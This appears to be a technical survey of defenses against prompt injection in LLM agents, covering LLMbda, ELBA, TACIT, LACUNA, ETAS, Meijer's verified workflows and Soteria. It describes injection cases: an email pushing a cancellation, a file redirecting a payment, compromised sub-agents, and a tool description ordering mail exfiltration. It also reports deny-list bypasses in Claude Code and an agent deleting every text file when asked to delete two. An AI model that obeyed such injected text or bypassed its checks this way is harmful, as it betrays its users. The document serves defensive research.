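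### A language for agents with noninterference built in

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference that still lets agents do useful work. They found gaps in how earlier agent designs track information, including leaks through skipped branches and through retry loops outside the tracked code. In response, they designed LLMbda, a small language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions.

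In the basic version, a label is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret. The empty set means trusted and public. A label l may flow to a label m, written l ⊑ m, if m contains everything in l. Every value has a label. The conversation with the model also has one, which is the union of the labels of all messages sent in it.

Programs have three main operations on conversations. The operator "@" sends a prompt and returns the model's reply, "fork" runs an expression in a temporary copy of the conversation, and "clear" empties the conversation. The interpreter parses each reply as code and runs it with pc set to the conversation's label. Everything the code computes therefore has at least that label, and the proofs hold regardless of what the model writes.

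With these operations, a programmer can write the dual-LLM pattern as a short library function that forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks the model a question there. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder, but an email from the other participant contains an injected request to send a cancellation instead. An agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation. A second agent sent the reminder. It had the model write a program before reading the email, and the program used the quarantine function only to extract the sender's address. The sending tool checked that the subject and body were trusted, so by noninterference no text in the email could have changed them. The recipient's address was still untrusted, which the tool's policy allowed, so an attacker could have changed where the reminder went.

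The rule against leaks through skipped branches also applies to conversations. A program may send a message only if pc ⊑ the conversation's current label. Garby and colleagues illustrate the rule with a short program whose secret is either "true" or "false". The program first sends the prompt "Remember this value: x = false". If the secret is "true", it then sends "Set x = true". Either way, it ends by asking the model what x is. In the run they show, the secret is "true".

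The first prompt contains nothing secret, so the conversation's label stays empty. The condition on the second prompt has the label S, which raises pc to {S} inside the branch. The program then tries to send "Set x = true" to a public conversation. Since {S} does not flow to the empty label, the interpreter stops with an error.

If the program raised the conversation's label to {S} at that point, the model's final answer would be labelled secret only when the program took the branch. If the secret were "false", the program would skip the branch, the conversation would stay public, and the model would presumably answer "false" with a public label. Anyone who received that answer would know the secret. The conversation has the same role as temp in the earlier program. The programmer can avoid the error by labelling the first message S. The conversation is then secret in both runs, the program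 finishes, and the answer is secret whether or not the program took the branch.

### Noninterference for a model that answers at random

Ordinary noninterference requires two runs to give the same public result. A language model samples its replies, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. The theorem must therefore compare the probabilities of results.

Blocked runs complicate the comparison. In the example above, the program stops if the secret is "true" and finishes if it is "false", so the probabilities of its results differ. Most information-flow systems offer a termination-insensitive guarantee, which allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes but nothing else. Garby and colleagues combine this guarantee with the probabilistic one in termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI).

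Take an observer who can see all data whose label flows to m. Write C₀ ~ₘ C₁ if two conversations look the same to this observer, and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ if two programs do. Let ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ give the probability of each result the observer might see when program e runs from conversation C. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the run never finishes. TIPNI then states:

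if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

Two lists of probabilities μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third list ω that adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both of them for every result. In other words, letting more of the unfinished runs finish could make the two lists equal.

Suppose a program answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 for one value of a secret, and gives each answer with probability 0.4 for the other value. The smallest candidate for ω gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". These add up to 0.9, which is below the limit of 1, so the lists are compatible. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 for one value and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, and the program would violate TIPNI. If the program always finishes for both values, compatible lists must be identical.

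Compatibility also limits the leak. Let Δ(μ, ν) be half the sum of the differences |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all results q, and let div be the probability of not finishing. Each difference equals twice the larger probability minus the sum of the two. The larger probabilities add up to at most 1, because ω covers them, and the lists themselves add up to 1 − div(μ) and 1 − div(ν). Hence

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

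In the yes-or-no example, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. In the "remember this value" program, one run never finishes and the other always does (if the model always replies), so Δ and the bound are both ½. But Δ counts only the results of finished runs, and someone who sees the program finish learns the secret with certainty.

The proof that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI uses a second way of running programs. This method skips any part of a computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and substitutes a dummy value. Every visible result is at least as likely under this method as in a real run, because skipping a step can only remove chances to get stuck. The probabilities are also the same for both inputs, since this method never uses the parts in which the inputs differ. These probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

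### Endorsement along one dimension

Like FIDES, LLMbda allows endorsement. Its "endorse" operation replaces only the integrity part of a label. If the target label has integrity i₁ and the value has confidentiality s₂, the result has the label

pc ⊔ ⟨i₁, s₂⟩.

Endorsing an untrusted secret as trusted therefore leaves it secret. Code built from an attacker's text runs with an untrusted pc, and because endorsement joins the value's label with pc, any endorsement inside that code still produces an untrusted value.

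Endorsement necessarily breaks noninterference for integrity, since its purpose is to let untrusted data influence trusted results. A second theorem shows that it cannot break confidentiality. The theorem applies to an observer who may see data at every level of trust but only some levels of secrecy. Moving a value from untrusted to trusted reveals nothing new to this observer, who could already see both kinds, because the value's secrecy does not change. TIPNI therefore holds for this observer whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. With the roles of trust and secrecy swapped, the same proof shows that declassification may release secrets but cannot make untrusted data trusted.

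Garby and colleagues also describe two restricted forms of endorsement. One marks each endorsed value and blocks it from being endorsed again, which prevents chains of endorsements. The other, modelled on the restricted answer types in FIDES, accepts only values from a fixed list of n, so each endorsement should let an attacker pass on at most log₂ n bits. They have not proved formal guarantees for either form.

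### A verified agent on the banking tasks

The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and the theorems are about that same interpreter. According to Garby and colleagues, it is the first agent harness (the software that calls the model and runs its output) whose own executable has machine-checked security theorems. The proofs treat the model as a function that returns a reply for each combination of call number and conversation. A further theorem shows that drawing this function at random and running the interpreter gives the probabilities in the definition of TIPNI. This assumes that each reply is an independent sample that depends only on the conversation. A provider that reused stored replies would break the assumption. The proofs also do not cover the code that contacts the provider over the network.

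The researchers used LLMbda to write an agent called RANDORI. Its model writes a program for the whole task and tries it on mock data, where payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder text. If the program fails, the model reads the error and tries again. Errors from mock data can't carry an attacker's text into the next attempt, as errors from real files could. The model then writes a final version, which runs on the real data and may contain endorsements that the model chose before the agent read anything untrusted.

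They tested RANDORI on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL, an earlier agent that also writes code and uses the dual-LLM pattern. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, over three repetitions.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | – | 62.5 | 54.2 |
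| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | – | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | – | 37.5 |

RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them on. The second comparison is unfair to CaMeL, because RANDORI's tools enforce only part of CaMeL's policy. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points on either side of each figure.

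Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, which paired each task with nine injections and repeated each pair three times on each of three models. But for 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program before reading any data is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels much. Even with its policies off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but five of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The benchmark therefore provides only modest evidence about what label checks add.

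Both successful attacks came from the same pair, with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. RANDORI's program endorsed the details from the file, so the payment tool accepted them. This contradicts neither theorem, because the confidentiality guarantee still held and the integrity guarantee does not cover data the program has endorsed. Without endorsement, the tool's check blocks the attack, but it also blocks legitimate bills.

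The guarantee is much stronger for a program with no endorsements, which cannot get past the checks in the tools even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes it. Once endorsement is available, the outcome depends on whether the planning model uses it sensibly, because the calculus does not stop the model from endorsing too much. In the file task, the user had in effect told the agent to trust the file.

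### Channels and assumptions outside the proofs

None of these theorems covers timing. If an agent takes longer to reply when a confidential ledger is long, the delay reveals something about the ledger. Denning excluded such covert channels from her model in 1976. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network packets, and assume that attackers cannot see the queries sent to the model.

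Stopping can reveal more than one bit if an observer sees the program's output along the way. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, describes a program that publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the secret number, then loops forever. The last number published is the secret, yet standard information-flow tools accept the program. The paper also proves that a program meeting its termination-insensitive condition cannot reliably leak a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. That protects a long cryptographic key much better than a four-digit code, which this program reveals after at most 10,000 outputs. The LLMbda theorem compares only the final states of runs, but a live agent may send many messages before it stops.

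Another assumption is that the tools have no effects outside the program. RANDORI's tools are functions inside the LLMbda program, and its bank account is a record that those functions update. A real payment service might write the amount to a public log, and no theorem about the calculus would cover that leak.

The proofs also cannot detect a wrong label or a missing check. Girrens and Wang point out that when each tool has its own detailed policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. RANDORI's published banking policies label the contents of files as untrusted, but not transaction records. In their FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues treated the subject lines of those records as untrusted because at least one AgentDojo attack targets them. If a tool returns such a line without a label, the theorem still holds, but the attacker's text counts as trusted data.

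## Can a type checker reject an unsafe agent program before it runs?

Garby and colleagues designed a new language for agents and proved theorems about it. Existing programming languages already have type checkers that reject some unsafe programs, and several research groups now have agents write their actions in such a language. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use Haskell in *Language-Based Agent Control*, and call their implementation ELBA. To act, the model writes a Haskell expression instead of a tool call. The expression runs only if the type checker confirms that it has the type the developer fixed in advance. Otherwise, the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again.

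### Types that limit what a program can do

Haskell is a pure language, so a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside the program. A function from text to text, written String → String, can compute new text but cannot read a file or send a message. An operation that interacts with the outside world has a type such as IO String, which describes an action that produces text when it runs. Types that record which effects a computation may have are called effect types.

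IO is too permissive for an agent because it allows every effect. *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the manual for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, explains how to make a narrower type. The developer wraps IO in a new type, RIO, and writes one operation that reads a permitted file and one that writes to a permitted file. The module that defines RIO exports these two operations but hides the constructor, the function that turns any IO action into an RIO action. Code outside the module can then build RIO programs only from permitted reads and writes, so it cannot build one that opens a network connection.

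Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to an agent that compiles a bibliography on a given topic. Its programs have the effect type BibIO, which allows only the operations the job needs. A second type, Trusted, prevents the agent from adding invented references. Trusted is an abstract type, so only functions in its own module can create its values. Those values come only from the approved database, so an entry's type proves its origin. The bibliography accepts only Trusted entries. The model can search, select and sort entries, but a reference it writes from memory is a plain string, and a program that tries to add one to the bibliography fails the type check.

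In a test on 100 topics with Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of the 1,002 citations from a conventional agent with a web search tool. The types guarantee only where an entry came from, so a real paper on the wrong subject would pass, as would a mistake in the database.

### Capabilities and sub-agents

A second example gives an agent access to part of a file system. It uses capabilities, which are unforgeable values whose possession is the permission to use a resource. In ELBA a file capability has the abstract type Path and stands for one directory and everything below it. The operation that reads a file has the type

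readRIO : Path → RIO String.

A program that tries to read "/etc/passwd" by name fails the type check because the name is a string, not a Path. The developer starts the agent with a Path for one root directory. The agent can derive narrower capabilities from that Path, such as root // "input.txt" for access to a single file, but no operation derives a wider one.

The type checker cannot determine which file a name refers to, since a file inside the directory may be a symbolic link to one outside it. The // operator therefore resolves the path when the program runs, following any links, and rejects a result outside the original directory.

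Products such as Claude Code also control file access by matching shell commands against text patterns. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault from March 2026 in which Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against its deny list. An agent can get around a rule against reading a file by using Python to open it. ELBA blocks both workarounds because it attaches permissions to the file rather than to the wording of a command.

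An ELBA program can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which writes another program. That program has to fit into the place where the parent calls it. Every step of an RIO program must itself have an RIO type, so the sub-agent can use only RIO operations, and only on files for which it receives a Path. The parent may pass on a narrower capability than its own, but it has no way to pass on a wider one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the general rule for a chain of delegations s₁ → s₂ → … → sₖ, where Cap(s) is the set of capabilities that s holds:

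Cap(sₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₂) ⊆ Cap(s₁).

This limits what a sub-agent can do, but not how it influences its parent. A sub-agent that is only allowed to read one file could, if that file is hostile, return text that persuades the parent to delete another file, which the parent is authorized to do. Preventing this requires tracking where the text came from.

### Labels checked while the program runs

ELBA does this with LIO, a Haskell library for information-flow control. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) presents LIO with proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a small model language. LIO labels data by secrecy and trust, much as FIDES does. The running computation has a current label that rises in the same way as the label on FIDES's history, up to a separate limit called the clearance.

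Suppose a program fetches a page from phony.com and writes the contents to a place that accepts only data the user vouches for. Both operations have LIO's effect type, so the program type-checks. When it runs, the fetch marks the computation as influenced by phony.com, and LIO stops the program with an error when it attempts the write.

The type checker determines which operations a program can contain and which types of value they accept. LIO checks whether a particular write is allowed, given what the program has already read. A type error appears before the program has called any tool, so the model can safely try again. ELBA does not retry after a label error, which can appear partway through a run, after earlier calls have already changed something.

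Labels spread in LIO as they do in FIDES, a problem that *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls label creep. LIO addresses it with an operation named toLabeled, which runs part of the computation separately, restores the previous label afterwards, and returns the result sealed in a labelled value. An ELBA agent can use toLabeled to have a sub-agent draft a message from untrusted pages. The agent then passes the sealed draft, without reading it, to a sending tool that checks the draft's label and recipient. The sub-agent keeps its tools, unlike the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern, and LIO blocks only the calls ruled out by what the sub-agent has read.

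### The guarantee and its condition

Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of traces, which here include only tool calls with visible effects. A property P belongs to a type t if every program of type t in the host language has a set of traces that satisfies P. For RIO, one such property is that every file the program opens lies under the root directory. Zhou and colleagues prove that every such property still holds after agent calls are added to the language, as long as each generated program passes the type checker before it runs.

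The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to program texts, so it does not assume the model is competent or well-intentioned. It replaces each agent call with an ordinary function of the same type that queries the model, checks the reply and evaluates it. Because generated programs may contain further agent calls, the proof uses induction on the number of sub-agent levels remaining. This produces a program in the original language with the same type and traces, and P already holds for all such programs.

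The theorem covers the scaffolding, the developer's code around the agent, only if it is written in the same typed language. The policy then covers the developer's mistakes as well as the model's. If a Python script acts on the agent's output, the theorem does not apply to that script. ELBA's AgentDojo tests cross this boundary because ELBA runs in Haskell and reaches the benchmark's Python code through a connection between processes, so the Python code is part of the trusted base.

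The host language's types must also be reliable, and ordinary Haskell's have loopholes. The function unsafePerformIO can hide any effect inside a function whose type is pure, and the Template Haskell feature can reach constructors that a module has hidden. Safe Haskell forbids both. According to GHC's documentation, it still accepts a library module marked "Trustworthy" on the author's word (users can restrict which packages may do this), and it does not protect compilation, during which arbitrary processes can start.

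### What happened when sub-agents obeyed the attacker

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack part of AgentDojo, which combines 21 user tasks with five injections to make 105 pairs. Their policy lowers an agent's privilege to that of any untrusted source it reads. All four models resisted every standard attack even with the policy off, so those attacks did not test the policy.

They therefore simulated sub-agents that an attacker fully controlled. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained the marker used in AgentDojo's direct injections, they removed the real task and left only the input, so the sub-agent carried out the attacker's instruction as its task. Seven runs of the 105 pairs gave 735 attacks per model.

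| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, policy on | Tasks completed, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 523 | 0 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 557 | 0 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 | 558 | 0 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 494 | 0 | 294 |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counts 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent opened one fixed web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found no leak or other violation.

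This is better evidence for label checks than the experiments described earlier, in which the models mostly did not follow the injections anyway. But the policy also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. The attacks caused almost none of that drop. With the policy on and no attack, the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, and each model's rate was within two percentage points of its rate under simulated compromise. With the policy off, they completed 14 to 18.

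Most of the loss seems to come from the run-time policy rather than the type checker. The models needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because a model could not produce a well-typed program. The labelled interface may also be harder to program against, which could explain some of the loss.

The policy is sound, meaning it never allows a call that violates it, but it is imprecise and can refuse harmless calls. A sub-agent that reads a colleague's message and posts a sensible reply gets the same label as one that obeys an instruction injected into the message, just as SPA's labels could not distinguish an honest invoice from a forged one. Like Kolluri and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues suggest asking a person to approve the calls the policy refuses.

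Earlier systems completed fewer tasks partly because of their architecture. With policies on and no attack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks, about half as many as ELBA. CaMeL writes its whole program before reading any data, whereas an ELBA agent can read a result and write a new program in response. The extra model calls made ELBA take about three times as long.

### Tracked capabilities in Scala

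Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built a similar system, TACIT, on the language Scala 3. Scala code can normally have side effects anywhere. An experimental extension called capture checking adds to each value's type the set of capabilities that the value can use. A function that writes its argument to a file f has the type

String →{f} Unit,

where Unit indicates that it returns no useful value. Without the set {f}, the type would describe a pure function, which holds no capabilities and so cannot write anywhere.

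TACIT uses this to catch leaks of secret data during type checking, whereas ELBA relies on LIO's run-time labels. TACIT puts the contents of a classified file in a wrapper called Classified. The wrapper's "map" operation applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again, but it accepts only pure functions. A program can use "map" to count the words in a secret contract. If the function also copied the contract to the file f, its type would contain {f} and the compiler would reject the program.

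Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. A program receives access to a directory for one block of code. If the block returns a function that would read a file later, the function's type includes the expired capability, so the compiler rejects the program.

Odersky and colleagues also want to keep secrets from the model that writes the program, since that model may run on another company's servers. When a program prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the agent receives only a placeholder. If a task requires a summary of a classified document, a separate trusted model writes it, and the summary stays wrapped as a classified value.

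A safe mode forbids the Scala features that would let code bypass the capture sets, such as reflection and unchecked type casts. Some checks happen only when the program runs. The library rejects paths outside the permitted directory, and it converts exceptions into ordinary values because an exception could carry information out of a pure function. The guarantee does not cover timing or the behaviour of external programs that the agent starts.

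TACIT protects the secrecy of classified files but not their integrity. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation, an agent can by default overwrite these files, including the list of keys that can be used to log in to a computer. Calls through the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools never reach the type checker, so users should switch those tools off.

The test paired 12 ordinary tasks with ten injections each and added 11 requests that asked for secrets outright or under a pretext. With the wrapper in place, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in response to two of the 11 requests, and MiniMax in response to eight requests and three injections. The wrapper protected against leaks regardless of how well each model had learned to refuse, although the test measured exactly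 the kind of leak that the wrapper prevents.

AgentDojo also tests whether an attacker can trigger actions. Its scoring counted one attack as successful across two models. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel. TACIT completed fewer Slack tasks than CaMeL with both models (40.0% compared with 48.6%, and 47.6% compared with 68.6%), but far more travel tasks with one of them.

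### Did typed languages make the agents worse at their tasks?

Using a typed language can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, even when the policies allow everything the tasks need, because the model may write the language badly. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, provides a second test of this. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`, and the model fills the gap with code that can use the surrounding variables and contain further agent calls. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If a piece subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number, the compiler rejects it before the subtraction runs, so the balance stays at 100.

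Both teams used τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed with ordinary tool calls and with typed Scala code.

| System and model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
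| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.0 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 43.9 |

Every model did slightly better with TACIT than with tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, however, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five issues.

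Both models did worse with LACUNA. Over all four τ²-bench domains, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% of tasks, against 90.0% with tool calls. This is a substantial loss, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. TACIT keeps the agent's usual loop and receives short snippets from it, whereas LACUNA's generated code has to manage the conversation as well. LACUNA's compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's retail snippets and 89% of the weaker Gemini model's telecom snippets, while at most 7.9% of any model's snippets needed a retry in TACIT. The two studies used different models and settings, so they do not isolate the cause, but the loss in performance seems to depend more on how much the model must express in Scala than on the type checking.

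LACUNA also let through 8 of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks. Zhao and colleagues point out that capabilities cannot stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. If Michelle's assistant may send mail, a program that mails her summary to the attacker passes the type checker unless the developer has restricted the recipients or wrapped the mail as classified. Zhou and colleagues forced their agents to obey the injections, but neither Scala team did, so the Scala teams' low attack counts partly reflect the models' resistance.

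### Effect types that include order

The effect types above determine which operations a program may use, but not their order. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, designed a language in which a developer can specify both. In their example, an agent proposes a change to a software project, and the program must request a person's approval before applying it. The developer attaches this rule to the function:

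Approval.request >> Repo.apply.

The compiler works out which sequences of requests the function could make and checks them against a finite-state machine built from the rule. If every sequence passes, the rule needs no further checking. If the compiler cannot decide, it leaves a monitor in the program that blocks any request made out of order.

The rule also applies to dry runs, where a developer replaces the real write with a harmless substitute. In most languages with effect types, a replaced operation disappears from the program's type, so a dry run could hide a write that nobody approved. ETAS records the request even when a substitute handles it. Tan and colleagues proved that programs obey such rules, but tested the safety checks only on a small scale. The compiler accepted two correct programs and rejected four faulty ones, and part of a coding agent behaved as expected in ten scripted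 scenarios.

The rule forbids any write before the first approval request but permits any sequence of calls after that, so a program could ask once and then apply ten different changes. It also does not cover the person's answer. The program has to test the answer with an ordinary "if" statement, and the host system has to check it again before writing anything. A rule requiring approval of each particular change would have to refer to the contents of the calls as well as their names.

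## What has to be proved about a whole plan before it runs?

To verify a rule about both the contents and order of calls, a checker has to follow values through the whole plan and work out what each step changes and what it leaves unchanged.

### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer proposes that the model write a complete workflow before it reads any data. The workflow is a structured text that lists the tool calls, names each result and gives the order of the steps. A checker examines it, and an interpreter runs it only if it passes. Meijer calls this "generate, verify, then execute".

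Michelle's workflow passes the fetched mail by name to a summarising tool, which is a language model. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the attacker's notice can distort the summary but cannot add a tool call to the workflow.

Hostile text can also reach the model before it writes the workflow. In another of Meijer's examples, the mail tool's description includes an instruction to send a summary of all fetched mail to an outside address. A model that follows it writes the sending step into the workflow. The checker therefore compares every workflow with a policy that specifies a source, a sink and a condition. For Michelle, the source is the result of the fetching tool, the sink is the body of an outgoing email, and the condition is that the recipient is outside her company. Programs such as CodeQL, which developers use to search code for unsafe data paths, can look for a path from source to sink.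 The workflow in this example contains one because the fetched mail goes into the summary, which goes into an email to the outside address. The checker rejects the workflow before the interpreter fetches any mail.

A rule about sources and sinks limits where data may go, but it does not prove that the plan does what the user asked for and nothing else. The checker needs a formal description of each tool's effects to prove that.

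### How deleting every text file can satisfy a request to delete two

In Meijer's example, a deletion tool accepts patterns such as "*.txt", which matches every text file. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a workflow that deletes "*.txt" in a single call, because that is shorter than deleting the files one by one.

Let F be the set of files before a call and F′ the set afterwards. The obvious contract for the tool, when called with pattern p, is:

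for every file f, if f matches p, then f ∉ F′.

The obvious goal for the workflow is:

foo.txt ∉ F′ and bar.txt ∉ F′.

Both names match "*.txt", so the contract implies the goal. A verifier would accept the workflow, and its proof would be correct, because the goal doesn't cover any other file. A statement of what an action changes doesn't specify what happens to everything else, a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and called the frame problem.

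The remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool's contract:

for every file f, if f does not match p, then f ∈ F′ exactly when f ∈ F.

He writes that the "*.txt" workflow then fails to verify, but this condition alone would not reject it, because the workflow still achieves the stated goal. The goal needs a frame condition of its own:

for every file f other than foo.txt and bar.txt, f ∈ F′ exactly when f ∈ F.

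Now the verifier can find a counterexample. If the folder also contains notes.txt, the single call deletes that file, but the goal requires keeping it. The workflow would be harmless in a folder with no other text files, but the proof has to cover every folder.

The tool's frame condition lets the verifier accept the correct workflow, which deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt. The condition ensures that foo.txt stays deleted, because it does not match the second call's pattern, and that all other files survive both calls. Without the condition, the second call's contract would describe only bar.txt, and the verifier could not rule out that foo.txt had reappeared.

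In a later talk, the basis of AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), Meijer has the model supply a proof along with the plan, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. The article illustrates this with a tiny language whose plans can read a file, remove a file or finish. Its safety rule has cases for reading and finishing but none for removing, so no plan that removes a file can have a proof. When a plan reads a file, the proof must show that the remaining steps are safe for any text the file might contain.

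Such a proof excludes only the behaviour its rule describes. Meijer began the talk by describing how he lost a file when Claude Code ran a command that emptied it without removing it. A rule against removing files would not prevent this if the plan language could also write to files.

### Plans as typed programs

Researchers worked on proofs about plans before language models wrote any. Since the 1970s, AI planners have searched for sequences of actions that lead from an initial state to a goal. Their standard input language, PDDL, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, translated such plans into programs in Agda, a language whose types can express logical statements. A plan f has the type

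{P} ⇝ {Q}

if it leads from any state that satisfies P to one that satisfies Q. Checking the program's type therefore checks the plan.

The usual example is a robot hand that has to stack block *a* on block *b*. Both blocks start on the table and are clear, meaning nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. To pick up *a*, the hand must be empty and *a* must be clear and on the table. Afterwards, the hand is holding *a*. To put *a* on *b*, *b* must be clear and the hand must be holding *a*. The description of the first action does not mention *b*, so a frame rule carries the fact that *b* is clear over to the second action.

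Hill and colleagues allow the frame rule only for single actions, because applying it to a summary of several could prove something false. Suppose one action covers a and uncovers b, and the next uncovers a again. The summary of both actions records that a starts and ends clear but omits b, so the frame rule would allow a proof that b stayed covered, although the first action uncovered it.

The soundness theorem states that if f has the type {P} ⇝ {Q}, then running f in any world that satisfies P produces a world that satisfies Q. Agda has checked the proof. The theorem assumes a well-formed action handler, meaning that whatever carries out the actions changes the world as described. A gripper that sometimes drops a block violates this assumption, and the type checker cannot detect the violation.

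The descriptions must also be consistent. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues assumed that no state contains both a fact and its negation. To show why this assumption matters, they defined an action that leaves the hand both empty and not empty. A plan using this action passed the type checker, and the assumption then led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The 2020 version builds consistency into its rules. For example, it rejects a plan to drive a car from the museum to the museum, because the action's effects state both that the car is at the museum and that it is not. PDDL planners disagree about where the car ends up.

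Type-checking took 10 seconds for a plan with ten block movements and 42 seconds for an 11-action plan in another standard test domain. The second proof applied nearly 900 rules, 865 of them uses of the frame rule, so most of the proof restated what had not changed. Hill and colleagues attribute this to their proof generator, which carries over every fact at every step even if no later action needs it. A follow-up paper, *Actions you can handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021), lets users prove more general properties of plans in Agda.

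These plans are fixed sequences of actions, which work when the initial state is known in advance. But an airline's agent may have to look up a booking to find out how old it is. Its plan then needs branches, and the proof has to cover all of them.

### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Dantas and colleagues rank the enforcement of safety over whole plans, as opposed to single actions, among the most important open problems in the field. *Soteria*, by researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, addresses it for branching plans that a language model writes. Each policy is a formula about the trace of tool calls. For example, an airline forbids its agent to cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it:

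for every call c to cancel_reservation, there is a call d to check_no_flown such that d comes before c, d and c have the same reservation number, and d returned "true".

The formula refers to the arguments and results of calls as well as their order, so checking one reservation does not permit the agent to cancel another. A second rule in the paper's example allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking.

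Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, which is a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and its guard is a condition that must be true before the plan can take it. Here is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation, where "rid" is the reservation number:

```
LOOKUP:       resv := get_reservation(rid)              → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs := hours_difference(resv.time, now)   → CHECK_RULES
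CHECK_RULES:  if hrs ≤ 24                               → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                                 → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    res := cancel_reservation(rid, reason)    → DONE
```

The plan ends successfully at DONE or refuses the request at NOT_PERMITTED. It checks the booking's age but not whether the customer has flown. The cancellation tool would not catch the mistake, because it does not enforce the airline's policy.

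### Deriving the proof obligations

At each state s, Soteria computes a symbolic state Σ(s). This is a formula that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have when the plan reaches s. Suppose a transition from s to s′ has the guard g and calls tool a with arguments v, producing the result r. If Q is the tool's postcondition, then

Σ(s′) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q(v, r).

If several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". In the cancellation plan, the symbolic states build up as follows:

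Σ(LOOKUP) = rid is a valid reservation number

Σ(CHECK_AGE) = Σ(LOOKUP) ∧ the postcondition of get_reservation

Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Σ(CHECK_AGE) ∧ the postcondition of hours_difference

Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Σ(CHECK_RULES) ∧ hrs ≤ 24

Σ(NOT_PERMITTED) = Σ(CHECK_RULES) ∧ hrs > 24

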